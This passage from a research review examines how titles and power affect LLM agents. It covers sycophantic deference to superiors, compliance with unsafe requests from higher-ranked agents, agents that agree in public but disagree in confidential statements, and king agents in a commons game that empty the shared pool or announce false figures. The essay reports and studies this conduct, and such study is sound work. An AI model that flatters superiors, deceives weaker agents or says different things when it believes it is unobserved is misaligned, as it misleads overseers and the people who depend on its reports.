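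This matches what Barkett's senior agents did, but the measurements include none of the titled agent's choices after turn 2. They show that it was less inclined to share the first speaker's preference at that turn, but not whether it held that position for the next ten turns.

Even that may not be due to rank. The two General Public agents ran on the same model with the same prompt, at a setting that removes most randomness, so they were likely to agree. Any change of name might make them disagree. Riedl's guessing game showed a similar effect, since personas with no bearing on the task made copies of one model behave differently. The experiment lacks an agent with a different name that implies no rank, such as "Reader B". If Reader B also chose differently from General Public, the title would not be the cause. Barkett's equal pair has the same weakness, because its two agents also shared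 one description.

Choi and colleagues also report that a titled agent has no influence when it stays neutral, meaning it gives both texts the same score. GPT-4o did this in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the title and the texts. Between turns 1 and 4, General Public's agreement with the titled agent fell by 31 to 36 points when that agent was neutral and rose by 29 to 36 points when it took a side.

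A simpler account is that General Public became more decided as the conversation went on. On the Topical-Chat texts where the titled agent was neutral, General Public was also neutral in 43 to 64% of cases at first, but in no more than 10% by turn 4. An agent that starts undecided and later picks a side will agree less often with neutral partners and more often with partners who have picked a side, whatever their titles. A comparison with the untitled pair could have settled this, but the breakdown by neutral and non-neutral choices omits that pair.

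### The same wrong answer from different sources

Showing an agent the same message under different source labels avoids the problem of identical prompts, because only the stated source changes. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, then showed it a message with a wrong answer. The introduction to the message varied, attributing it to a teammate, an unverified tool or nobody.

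The attribution made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer in 27% of cases when the message was attributed to a teammate, 25% when it was attributed to an unverified tool and 28% when it had no source. Without any message, it gave the wrong answer in 2% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 switched less often and also showed no clear pattern, with only 64 to 70 questions for each model. Models can therefore give up a correct answer because of a message's content alone. However, none of these labels expressed a rank, and "teammate" is a weak label.

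Stronger labels do seem to matter. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone before them had. The model saw a picture and chose between two options, such as which of two colours matched a reference. Before answering, it read the replies of up to ten earlier participants, all wrong. The researchers measured conformity as the probability that the model then gave to the wrong option.

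The model conformed more when the prompt described the earlier participants as scientists, policemen or judges than when it gave no description, and less when it described them as kids or chatbots. The descriptions that raised conformity did so by up to 15 to 20%, averaged over each of three visual tasks. Most of these results come from one model, Qwen2.5 32B, although Bellina and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models.

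Police officers have no special skill at matching colours, so the label should have had no effect if models deferred only to relevant expertise. The result therefore favours the idea that models reproduce habits of deference found in human writing. They might still be inferring reliability from the label, though, by treating a police officer as a careful witness and a child as a careless one.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also compared identical information from different sources, including friends, human experts and other language models, and found that human experts carried more weight than other models. Agents in a group may therefore give the title "expert" less weight when they know its holder is another model. Barkett's prompts described a partner with a human career, which could have made the title more persuasive than it would be in an ordinary software system.

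### Authority over a whole group

Pairs and lists of answers leave out most of what happens in a group. *GILCID* (2026) measures groupthink, the tendency of a group to put agreement ahead of critical examination, along with polarisation, silence among minorities and pressure to conform. It treats the group's authority, its size and the type of task as possible influences. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), whose own experiment concerns chairs with the power to rule, summarises *GILCID*'s finding as an increase in groupthink when agents carry authority labels. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with a null result.

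*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports such a null result. The paper is about pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. Each simulation gave 20 agents a policy to discuss, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. After a private check of the agents' beliefs, randomly chosen agents spoke over two rounds.

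The 100 scenarios covered five levels of authority behind the policy, from a few people casually mentioning it to an order from a chief executive, a government or another top authority. Across eight models, opponents who spoke in public failed to voice opposition in 80 to 88% of cases. The rate did not rise with authority and was highest at the lowest level.

YS concludes that agents respond to the presence of a norm and not to the strength of the authority behind it. However, the difference between authority levels was significant across all 800 simulations (p = 0.005), though not for six of the eight models individually. The results don't follow the order of authority, so the difference may come from the levels' topics. Each level used its own 20 scenarios, so a mandate about office attendance was never compared with a casual remark on the same topic.

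The design also narrowed the contrast between levels of authority. GPT-5.4 wrote 90 of the scenarios and was told to make dissent "socially costly" at every level. Opponents' prompts told them why they might be in the minority and asked them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". When YS removed both instructions, conformity remained between 52 and 92%, depending on the model, but that test did not compare levels. A casual remark and an executive order could well have different effects on agents under less pressure.

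### Why the results differ

Barkett and Choi and colleagues gave authority to an agent in the conversation, while in YS's simulations it belonged to someone outside the conversation, such as a chief executive who had approved the policy. If a title works largely by making its holder more stubborn, it should have little effect on a discussion in which no participant holds it.

The model in Bellina and colleagues' study read a list of past answers, so stubbornness in another agent can't explain the result. The label must have affected the model that read it. But the questions had right answers, so the label could serve as evidence about who was likely to know them. A chief executive's order isn't evidence that a disliked policy is good. It gives agents a reason to keep quiet, and YS's agents already had several other reasons to do so.

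Once a title carries information, deferring to it can be the right choice. Suppose two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If one agent is right with probability p and its partner with probability q, the chance that the partner is right in this case is:

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When two agents disagree and both are right 70% of the time, the partner has a 50% chance of being right, so neither has a reason to defer. If the partner's title is good evidence that it is right 90% of the time, that chance rises to 79%, and the agent should usually switch. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction: cues of authority help when expertise correlates with correctness, but do harm when the designated expert is biased, out of date or wrong.

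In Barkett's identical pairs, the title was false because the senior expert was a copy of the trainee, with no more experience of film reviews. A trainee that deferred was responding sensibly to its prompt, but its partner was no more likely to be right.

The senior's behaviour was harder to justify. When two raters are equally good and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings has half the error variance of either one, so both should move towards the middle. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so averaging helps less, but it still helps. By that standard the equal pairs did well, and the title led the senior to ignore useful evidence. Barkett doesn't report whether accuracy suffered, although every review was labelled positive or negative.

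If agents infer competence from what they are told about a partner, its track record should sway them more than its job title. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open-weight models, in debates between copies of the same model. The study varied what the prompt said about the sender of a message and measured how far the message shifted the receiving model's preference from its own answer towards the sender's. In all three models, a stated track record shifted the preference more than a professional title did.

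A reasonable agent would put them in that order, which counts against the view that titles work only as commands. It also fits Barkett's pilot, in which credentials alone had little effect. But the record in Batra and colleagues' test was another sentence in the prompt, which the model could not check. An agent that weighs records sensibly can still defer to the wrong partner if the record is made up, as the trainee's senior expert was.

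## When an agent yields to a superior, is it sycophancy?

When a junior agent drops its answer for its superior's, the transcript rarely shows why. The superior may have made a good argument or given a legitimate order. The junior may be playing the meek role its prompt suggests, or it may be telling the superior what it wants to hear. Only the last is sycophancy, and few experiments can isolate it. The closest ones suggest that rank alone has an effect of a few percentage points, while a stake in pleasing the superior has a large effect on some models.

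### Four reasons to give way

Suppose an analyst agent estimates that a project will take nine weeks. Its director, another agent, says it will take six, and the analyst changes its answer to six.

| Explanation | What happened | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The director pointed out that the parts had already arrived | The analyst moves just as far when an unranked agent makes the same point |
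| Obedience | The director, who sets the schedule, chose a six-week plan | The analyst plans for six weeks but still gives nine as its estimate |
| Role-play | The prompt cast the analyst as a timid junior | The analyst keeps to nine when the prompt casts it as an outspoken junior |
| Sycophancy | The director made clear that it favoured six | The analyst moves to twelve, on the same evidence, when the director favours twelve |

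The analyst might also yield because it reasonably treats rank as a sign of knowledge, but this explanation doesn't hold if it yields just as readily to a director who is usually wrong.

Sycophancy and role-play can overlap, since a model may flatter its superior because it is playing a junior who would. The resulting error is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Changing the persona might stop the yielding that comes from role-play without affecting other kinds.

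Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim. Models followed a credible outside source more often than they followed the user, and they followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. It made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The models therefore seem to have treated the claim mostly as information. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and *BASIL* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate the user's influence from the claim's.

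Nobody in these tests outranked the model, and every question had a right answer. Conversations between superiors and subordinates often lack both features.

### Ranked occupations

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi studied such conversations in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They chose 14 pairs of ranked occupations, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and chief financial officer and accountant. Each agent received a short description of a person in its occupation. Human raters saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of the pairs.

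To test persuasion, the researchers opened each conversation with two turns from an existing dialogue in which one speaker tries to persuade another. The agents then continued the conversation, with the persuader in either the higher or the lower occupation, and GPT-5 judged whether the persuader had succeeded. In a separate test, one agent made a request from a list of requests that models should refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other agent complied at least partly.

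| Model | Persuasion succeeds, lower-ranked speaker | Persuasion succeeds, higher-ranked speaker | Unsafe request succeeds, lower-ranked speaker | Unsafe request succeeds, higher-ranked speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
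| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Higher rank raised success rates slightly in every case, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points for unsafe requests. The 6.1-point gap in persuasion for Llama 3.1 8B is statistically significant. A gap as small as GPT-5's 2.5 points would need roughly 1,700 conversations in each condition to reach significance at the usual 5% level, so it is stronger evidence as part of the pattern across six models than alone.

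The persuasion results don't show that the listeners deferred to rank. Rank changed both agents' prompts, and a principal may argue with more confidence than a teacher. Replaying the same messages with the ranks swapped would show whether the listeners were deferring. The topics were also mostly matters of opinion, so it is hard to say whether being persuaded left the listener worse off.

It is easier to tell why an agent yields to a superior when the request is unsafe. A bishop's rank is no evidence that a request is safe, and no legitimate chain of command covers requests that the agent should refuse from anyone. If the agent complies anyway, role-play and sycophancy are the likelier explanations.

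Some of the agents' language suggests role-play. GPT-5 used "I" less and "we" more when it held the higher rank, as human leaders do. Lower-ranked agents did not match their partner's style significantly more than higher-ranked ones did. Vijjini and colleagues also compared two models before and after training on human preferences, and found no significant change in either gap. They infer that the effects come mainly from the models' initial training text. The result is evidence against the idea that training for approval makes agents defer to rank, but two models are not enough to rule it out.

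The researchers report that the influence of rank is strongest early in a conversation and then fades, but only slightly. Between turns 5 and 15, the persuasion gap between the two ranks fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.9 to 2.8 for GPT-5. Persuaders of both ranks became a little less successful. The gap would have grown if an early advantage were building into a lasting hierarchy.

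Larger models seemed to have smaller persuasion gaps in all three model families compared. The gap fell from 4.7 points in a small Qwen model to 1.8 in a large one, from 4.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 6.1 to 1.6 for Llama. The Llama figure is doubtful because the larger model's gap is 5.2 to 5.6 points in the turn-by-turn results. GPT-4.1's gap is also larger in those results, at about 6 points instead of 3.7.

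Finally, the researchers defined authority bias in the prompt and told agents to show none. With GPT-5, persuasion by higher-ranked speakers fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and by lower-ranked speakers from 15.7% to 1.6%. The gap almost vanished, but only because the agent had become nearly impossible to persuade. An unbiased agent would listen to the teacher as much as to the principal, but this one was rarely persuaded by either. For unsafe requests, where refusing everybody is the right outcome, the same kind of instruction cut compliance to 0.3% or less. The instruction against bias had much less effect on the small open-weight models, whose persuasion gaps stayed above 4 points.

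### What agents say in confidence

If a subordinate agrees with its superior in public and disagrees in private, the superior's arguments probably didn't persuade it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this contrast. Two copies of one model discussed for five rounds whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to take opposite sides and placed them in an institution where one could depend on the other, as a junior researcher depends on senior faculty.

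On each turn, the agent gave its position twice:

1. It wrote a statement that the prompt described as confidential. The other agent never saw it, and it did not enter the agent's own later history.
2. It wrote a public statement, which joined the shared transcript.

Each statement began with one of two labels, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse". Divergence is the share of turns on which the labels differ. The researchers tested ten models in three scenarios and five versions of the relationship, running each combination five times, for 750 runs in total.

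With the roles alone, the targeted agent's public and confidential positions diverged on 2.8% of turns. It rarely agreed with its counterpart in public or in confidence, so the difference in standing did not make it give way. Divergence rose to 39.9% in two other versions that added a reason to go along with the counterpart, such as a past favour or a coming decision on the agent's funding. Adding background that supported the agent's own position had no such effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise.

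Models differ widely around the average, and a low divergence does not always mean that the agent kept its position. The table shows six of the ten models. Its last two columns give the share of turns on which the targeted agent sided with its counterpart when it expected to depend on the counterpart later.

| Model | Divergence, past ties | Divergence, future dependence | Agrees in public | Agrees in confidence |
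|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 9% | 36% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 21% | 11% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 85% | 71% | 77% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 91% | 97% | 7% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and confidential statements never diverged under future dependence, but it sided with its counterpart a third of the time in both. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed more often in confidence than in public, which is the opposite of what flattery would produce. Only models such as GPT-5.4, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly diverged by agreeing in public and withdrawing that agreement in confidence.

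Some agents gave their reasons for yielding. One wrote privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and added that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

Such a statement is not necessarily what the agent really believes, because it is another output of the same model, written in response to a prompt that promises secrecy. People in novels and memoirs admit their doubts in confidential asides, and a model may express doubts because it is imitating that form. The 2.8% baseline limits this explanation, since the promise of secrecy alone seldom produced a different answer. Even so, the experiment can't show which statement is closer to a belief, or whether the model has a settled one. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential channel only as a comparison. A secret vote that decided the outcome would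 be better evidence, because it would show which position the agent acts on.

The divergence does not prove sycophancy either. The prompt told the model to play a junior researcher whose career was at risk, and a realistic portrayal might well include keeping quiet to protect a grant. This may also explain why the audience affected these agents but hardly affected Shapira and colleagues' models. Those models were answering factual questions and had been told that only correctness counted, whereas the debating agents had no correct answer to protect and had a good reason to please someone.

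### Leaning towards a superior's interest

An agent can also favour its superior when nobody has asked it to or argued for a position. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. A document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. The researchers varied whether the company was about to reach the target or narrowly miss it, and whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

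When the company was about to miss its target, models reporting to the chief executive moved 8.1 points towards a full cut, on a scale from 0 (fund everything) to 100 (cut everything), while those reporting to the auditor moved 4.3 points. The 3.8-point difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .065). A follow-up with four models gives clearer evidence. Recommendations moved by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

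Persuasion and obedience can't easily explain that contrast, because the evidence was the same and the supervisor gave no order. The comparison is close to the reversal test in the table of explanations, except that the models had to infer the supervisor's interest instead of being told a wish. However, the models were older and mostly small, and three of the eight in the main experiment showed no significant effect of the bonus when they reported to the chief executive. Including a sentence that called the bonus a conflict of interest and said it must not affect the advice cut the bonus's effect by 81%. So and Imas found that asking models to consider all stakeholders had almost no effect.

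### Pressure on an auditor

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tests the newest models more directly. Each model acted as an assistant to a human auditor and estimated a figure in a company's accounts. One such figure was the allowance for customers who will not pay, which management had recorded as $850,000 and the audit team had expected to be $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons for the gap, each worth $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

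After a model gave its estimate, it received a message from the engagement partner (who runs the audit), a fellow auditor or the client's finance chief. The sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but gave no new evidence. Wang kept the 371 cases in which the first estimate was the supported one, and counted a model as yielding if its estimate moved by more than $110,000 in the requested direction.

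| Models | Lower: partner | Lower: peer | Lower: client | Higher: partner | Higher: peer | Higher: client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-6 and Claude models | 2% | 1% | 0% | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 11% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90% | 35% | 2% | 92% | 50% | 4% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 19% | 13% | 6% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 4% of cases when a message expressed no disagreement and only asked them to confirm or revise. Granite's figures come from only 16 cases, and none of its effects is significant.

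The evidence stayed the same while the request changed direction, so the design can separate deference to a person from a general lean in one direction. Qwen3.8's answer moved up or down with the partner's request but barely moved with the client's, so it depended on both who was asking and what they wanted. Obedience may be part of this. A partner has the right to review the work and ask for another look, but auditing standards do not treat a partner's opinion as evidence, and the partner never told the model to record a particular figure.

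The GPT-6 and Claude models, by contrast, raised their estimates at the partner's request more often than they lowered them. If they had been trying to please the partner, they should have done both about equally often. They seem instead to have treated a colleague's objection as a reason for caution, since setting aside too much money is usually the safer mistake for an auditor. They were still changing their estimates without evidence, and when the partner asked for a higher figure, they did so at rates ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

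Wang then added a hint of personal gain for the human auditor. The partner mentioned the next promotion round, or the client mentioned a job opening. In the comparison messages, the added sentence was about a meeting or an office move. Models yielded in 52 of 1,484 cases with the hint and in 194 of 1,484 without it. When the client made the hint, models usually referred the matter to someone more senior, doing so in 611 of 742 cases, compared with 40 with the neutral sentence. When the partner made the hint, the GPT-6 models referred the matter to someone more senior in 72% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

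A career benefit reduced yielding in Wang's study, whereas career pressure increased public agreement in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates. The two studies used different models and also put them in different positions. Wang's models assisted someone else in a profession with written rules about inducements, while the debaters played the person whose career was at stake and had no such rules. Running the same models through both set-ups would show how much of the difference comes from role-play.

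Wang's prompts described every challenger as human, though each was only a few lines of text, much like a message from another agent. Models should still resist unsupported requests from other agents where the same professional rules apply, but how much they defer may change. If models trust human experts more than other models, as in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, a partner described as an AI system might have less influence. But a superior agent could keep arguing for many turns, while Wang's partner sent one message. Referring a problem upwards is also a weaker safeguard in an all-agent organisation, where the next level up may be another copy of the same model.

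### Giving way to equals

Agents also give way when nobody outranks them, so some of what looks like deference to a superior may be ordinary agreeableness. Yao and colleagues measured how much damage this does in experiments with troublemaker and peacemaker personas. Two or three debaters answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds, sometimes with a judge that chose the final answer. All ran on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B.

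Yao and colleagues use three measures:

- **Disagreement collapse** applies to debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share that do not end with everyone agreeing on the correct answer or, if there is a judge, with the judge choosing it.
- **Negative agreement** is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- **The sycophancy score** runs from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini reads the dialogue and rates how far an agent, whether debater or judge, echoes others instead of reasoning for itself.

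On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, disagreement between two Qwen agents collapsed 82% of the time without a judge and 41% with one. The 82% includes debates that ended in disagreement, so it overstates how often wrong answers won. Still, the pair without a judge scored 83.6%, lower than a single Qwen agent's 85.5%.

Among debaters, the sycophancy score correlated strongly with negative agreement (r = 0.90), partly because the two measures overlap. An agent that drops a correct answer to match its partner counts towards negative agreement, and GPT-5-mini looks for the same change of answer when scoring sycophancy. For judges, the score's correlation with collapse was weaker (r = 0.64). A judge that echoes a debater also raises the separate problem of capture.

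The researchers then tried every combination of the eight persona levels for pairs of debaters. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but the evidence for this is weak. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.87%, compared with 83.62% without personas. That is three more correct answers out of 1,221, and the best of 45 results would show a gain that small by luck. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, two troublemakers did best, at 82.1% against 81.0% without personas.

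The safer conclusion is that the debaters should not all be agreeable. Changing the judge's persona made little difference to accuracy, so telling the judge to be tough is unlikely to help much.

### How far newer models still defer

The latest models still defer, and results from one kind of pressure do not reliably predict results from another. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45 to 88% of previously correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers, but it was also the model that most often agreed with its counterpart in public and disagreed in private.

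Other tests suggest that recent models are much more robust. Wang cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced ones followed an authoritatively stated falsehood on at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model. The results may differ partly because the prompts present authority differently. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models may discount users who call themselves professors, since any user can make that claim, and respond more when the prompt attributes a view to "a Board-Certified Physician". Agents usually learn each other's titles from the developer's prompt, which is closer to the physician example.

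An agent that defers less may also accept fewer corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Half of the credible source's suggestions would have corrected a mistake. A subordinate that behaved like Opus 5 would often reject a superior's good advice along with the bad.

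Recent models can also defer to subordinates. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* tested agents in charge of accepting or rejecting research papers. These agents followed a majority of vague junior reviews, against the real decision on the submission, in 20% of cases with Claude Opus 5 and 71% with GLM-5.3. The model's own reading of the submission accounted for all of Opus 5's rate but only about a third of GLM-5.3's.

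In these experiments, the choice of model matters more than its release date. Wang's nine models were all current, yet how often they yielded to a partner who wanted a lower estimate ranged from almost never to always. The strongest commercial models did well where the evidence was on file and a professional rule was clear. There is much less reason to trust them with judgement calls that could win or lose a superior's favour, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that failed most often in the confidential-statement experiment, which nobody has repeated with their successors.

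Training a model not to flatter users may not stop it from yielding to a mistaken superior. Kumar and Chopra found one pattern of internal activity that appears when a source endorses a claim and another that appears when a user does, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with sources by 11 points and with users by 42. The two patterns overlap heavily, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that disabling the weights behind sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable corrections. Neither experiment involved ranked agents, but a superior agent is both a source of information and someone to please, so a model that has learned not to flatter could still accept its superior's mistaken report.

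## Does the title or the power behind it make agents dominate others?

Most of the titles discussed so far came with no formal power. For example, the "judge" in Choi and colleagues' conversations could argue but could not rule. Leaders usually have both a title and power, so researchers have to vary the two separately to find out which makes an agent dominate others. In one 2026 experiment, researchers varied only the title. They removed a dominant agent's title but kept its power, and the agent behaved as before.

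### A shared pool with a boss or a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, describes SovSim, a simulation in which four copies of one model live off a shared resource, much as several crews live off one fishery. The pool starts at $120, and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, every agent takes some multiple of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a ceiling of $120:

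next pool = min(120, 2 × what remains)

If less than $12 remains, the pool falls to zero and the game ends. A group that starts with a full pool can take $60 every round without shrinking it.

An agent's payoff for the round has two parts:

payoff = (what the agent took) / 3 + (what remains in the pool) / 4

Taking another $3 adds $1 to the agent's first part and removes 75 cents from everyone's second part. The agent gains 25 cents overall, while the other three lose $2.25 in total.

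Borah uses these rules in four games:

- **Citizens.** All four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, with a limit of $30 each. The king sees what they took and can then take everything that is left.
- **King who can lie.** The peasants no longer see the pool. The king announces its size before they choose, and the announcement can be false.

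No agent has a personality, background or name beyond its role. The prompts do not tell any agent to be greedy or generous, although they tell the king it has a "sovereign right" to what remains.

Suppose three peasants take $15 each from a full pool of $120, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, $60 remains, each player earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the pool recovers to $120. If he takes all $75, he earns 75/3 = $25, each peasant earns $5, and the game ends.

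The greedy king gains $5 by emptying the pool but gives up every later round. If the peasants kept taking $15, a king who never emptied the pool would earn $240 over 12 rounds, and one who emptied it only in the last round would earn $245. Even a completely selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to empty it.

### Survival under bosses and kings

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The citizens kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in 52 of 55 runs. The pool lasted that long in 36 runs with a boss, 15 with a king, and 7 with a king who could lie. The last column of the table gives the average share of the remaining pool that the king took each round in the ordinary king game.

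| Model | Rounds survived: citizens | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 26% |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 48% |
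| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 sustained the pool in every boss game and emptied it in the first round of every king game. The limit may explain this difference, since a boss can overuse the pool but cannot empty it in one move if the workers hold back. However, the comparison doesn't isolate power, because the titles also changed from boss and workers to king and peasants.

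GPT-4o-mini's kings ended the game in the first round. In one run, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72, which earned it $25.50. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and left enough for the pool to recover fully. In its written reasoning, the king compared payoffs for that round only. The model didn't apply its ability to work out a safe amount when it was king, though it answered all 50 questions correctly when Borah separately asked it how much an agent could sustainably take.

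Peasants caused some of the collapses. Those running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often took as much as they could because they expected the king to leave nothing. One o3 peasant reasoned that anything left over "will almost certainly be taken by the king". On average, o4-mini's peasants took $27 each in the first round, nearly double the sustainable share. Borah reports a strong correlation across the eleven models: the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool tended to collapse (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that takes everything ends the game.

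GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash were the only models that survived every king game. GPT-4o's kings took moderate amounts through the eleventh round and then about $75 in the twelfth. One explained, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability." A selfish king with some foresight would do the same, so GPT-4o's earlier restraint does not necessarily reflect a reluctance to dominate.

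Gemini 3.1 Flash is a better counterexample because its king, the most powerful agent, was usually the most restrained. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king did so in only one of twelve. But when the king could lie about the pool's size, the pool lasted only three rounds.

When the game allowed lying, kings on the six models Borah examined for it announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt had told them that the announcement did not have to be true, which comes close to suggesting a lie, so this is weak evidence that powerful agents deceive without encouragement. On those six models, the option to lie raised the king's share and made the payoffs less equal, but it did not significantly shorten the games.

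### How people behave as kings

Borah took the rules from an experiment with students at two American universities, reported in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). Each group of four played a single round. Groups left about as much in the pool with a boss as with equal players (p = .71), but significantly less with a king. Among the students, moving last made little difference unless the last mover could also take everything. The paper reports their choices under the headings "Type X" and "Type Y", which suggests but doesn't prove that no student was called a king.

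Borah reports that GPT-4o was the closest to the human kings, because it took $17.40 in the first round and they took $18.16. The two figures measure different things. Cox and colleagues plot the king's choice as $30 minus the amount taken, so that they can compare it with a second game. The $18.16 is what kings took beyond the first $30, which makes their average haul about $48. Borah's figure for what the peasants left is also an amount per peasant and not the total. With both corrections, the first round looks like this:

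| King | Left by the peasants | Taken by the king | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |

GPT-4o's kings were far more restrained than the students, and o4-mini's took the share closest to the students'. But a student king had no later rounds and so lost nothing by emptying the pool, while a model had eleven rounds to come. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models are more domineering than people.

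The students' second game bears more directly on titles. Each player began with $10 and could put some of it into a shared fund, which tripled it. The king could take from that fund. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool game, and the peasants behaved much the same, but the kings took far less. They went beyond the most selfish choice open to a peasant by an average of $0.63 in the fund game, compared with $18.16 in the pool game. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, because the peasants had given the money in the fund, whereas the pool started full and they could only deplete it.

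So people with identical power used it very differently depending on how the situation was set up. A title could plausibly have some effect too, because it is also a cue about what kind of situation a player is in.

### The same game without the titles

A model could act greedily as king simply because it is imitating the kings in its training text. Borah tested this with a neutral-label control, a rerun of the king game that renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" but kept the order of moves, limits, payoffs and information the same. The rerun used GPT-4o-mini, whose pool collapsed fastest among the six models in the main comparison, and GPT-4o, whose pool lasted longest.

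| Model | Labels | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Dominant agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | King and peasants | 0 of 5 | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Agent D and Agent A | 0 of 5 | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | King and peasants | 5 of 5 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | Agent D and Agent A | 5 of 5 | 30.0% |

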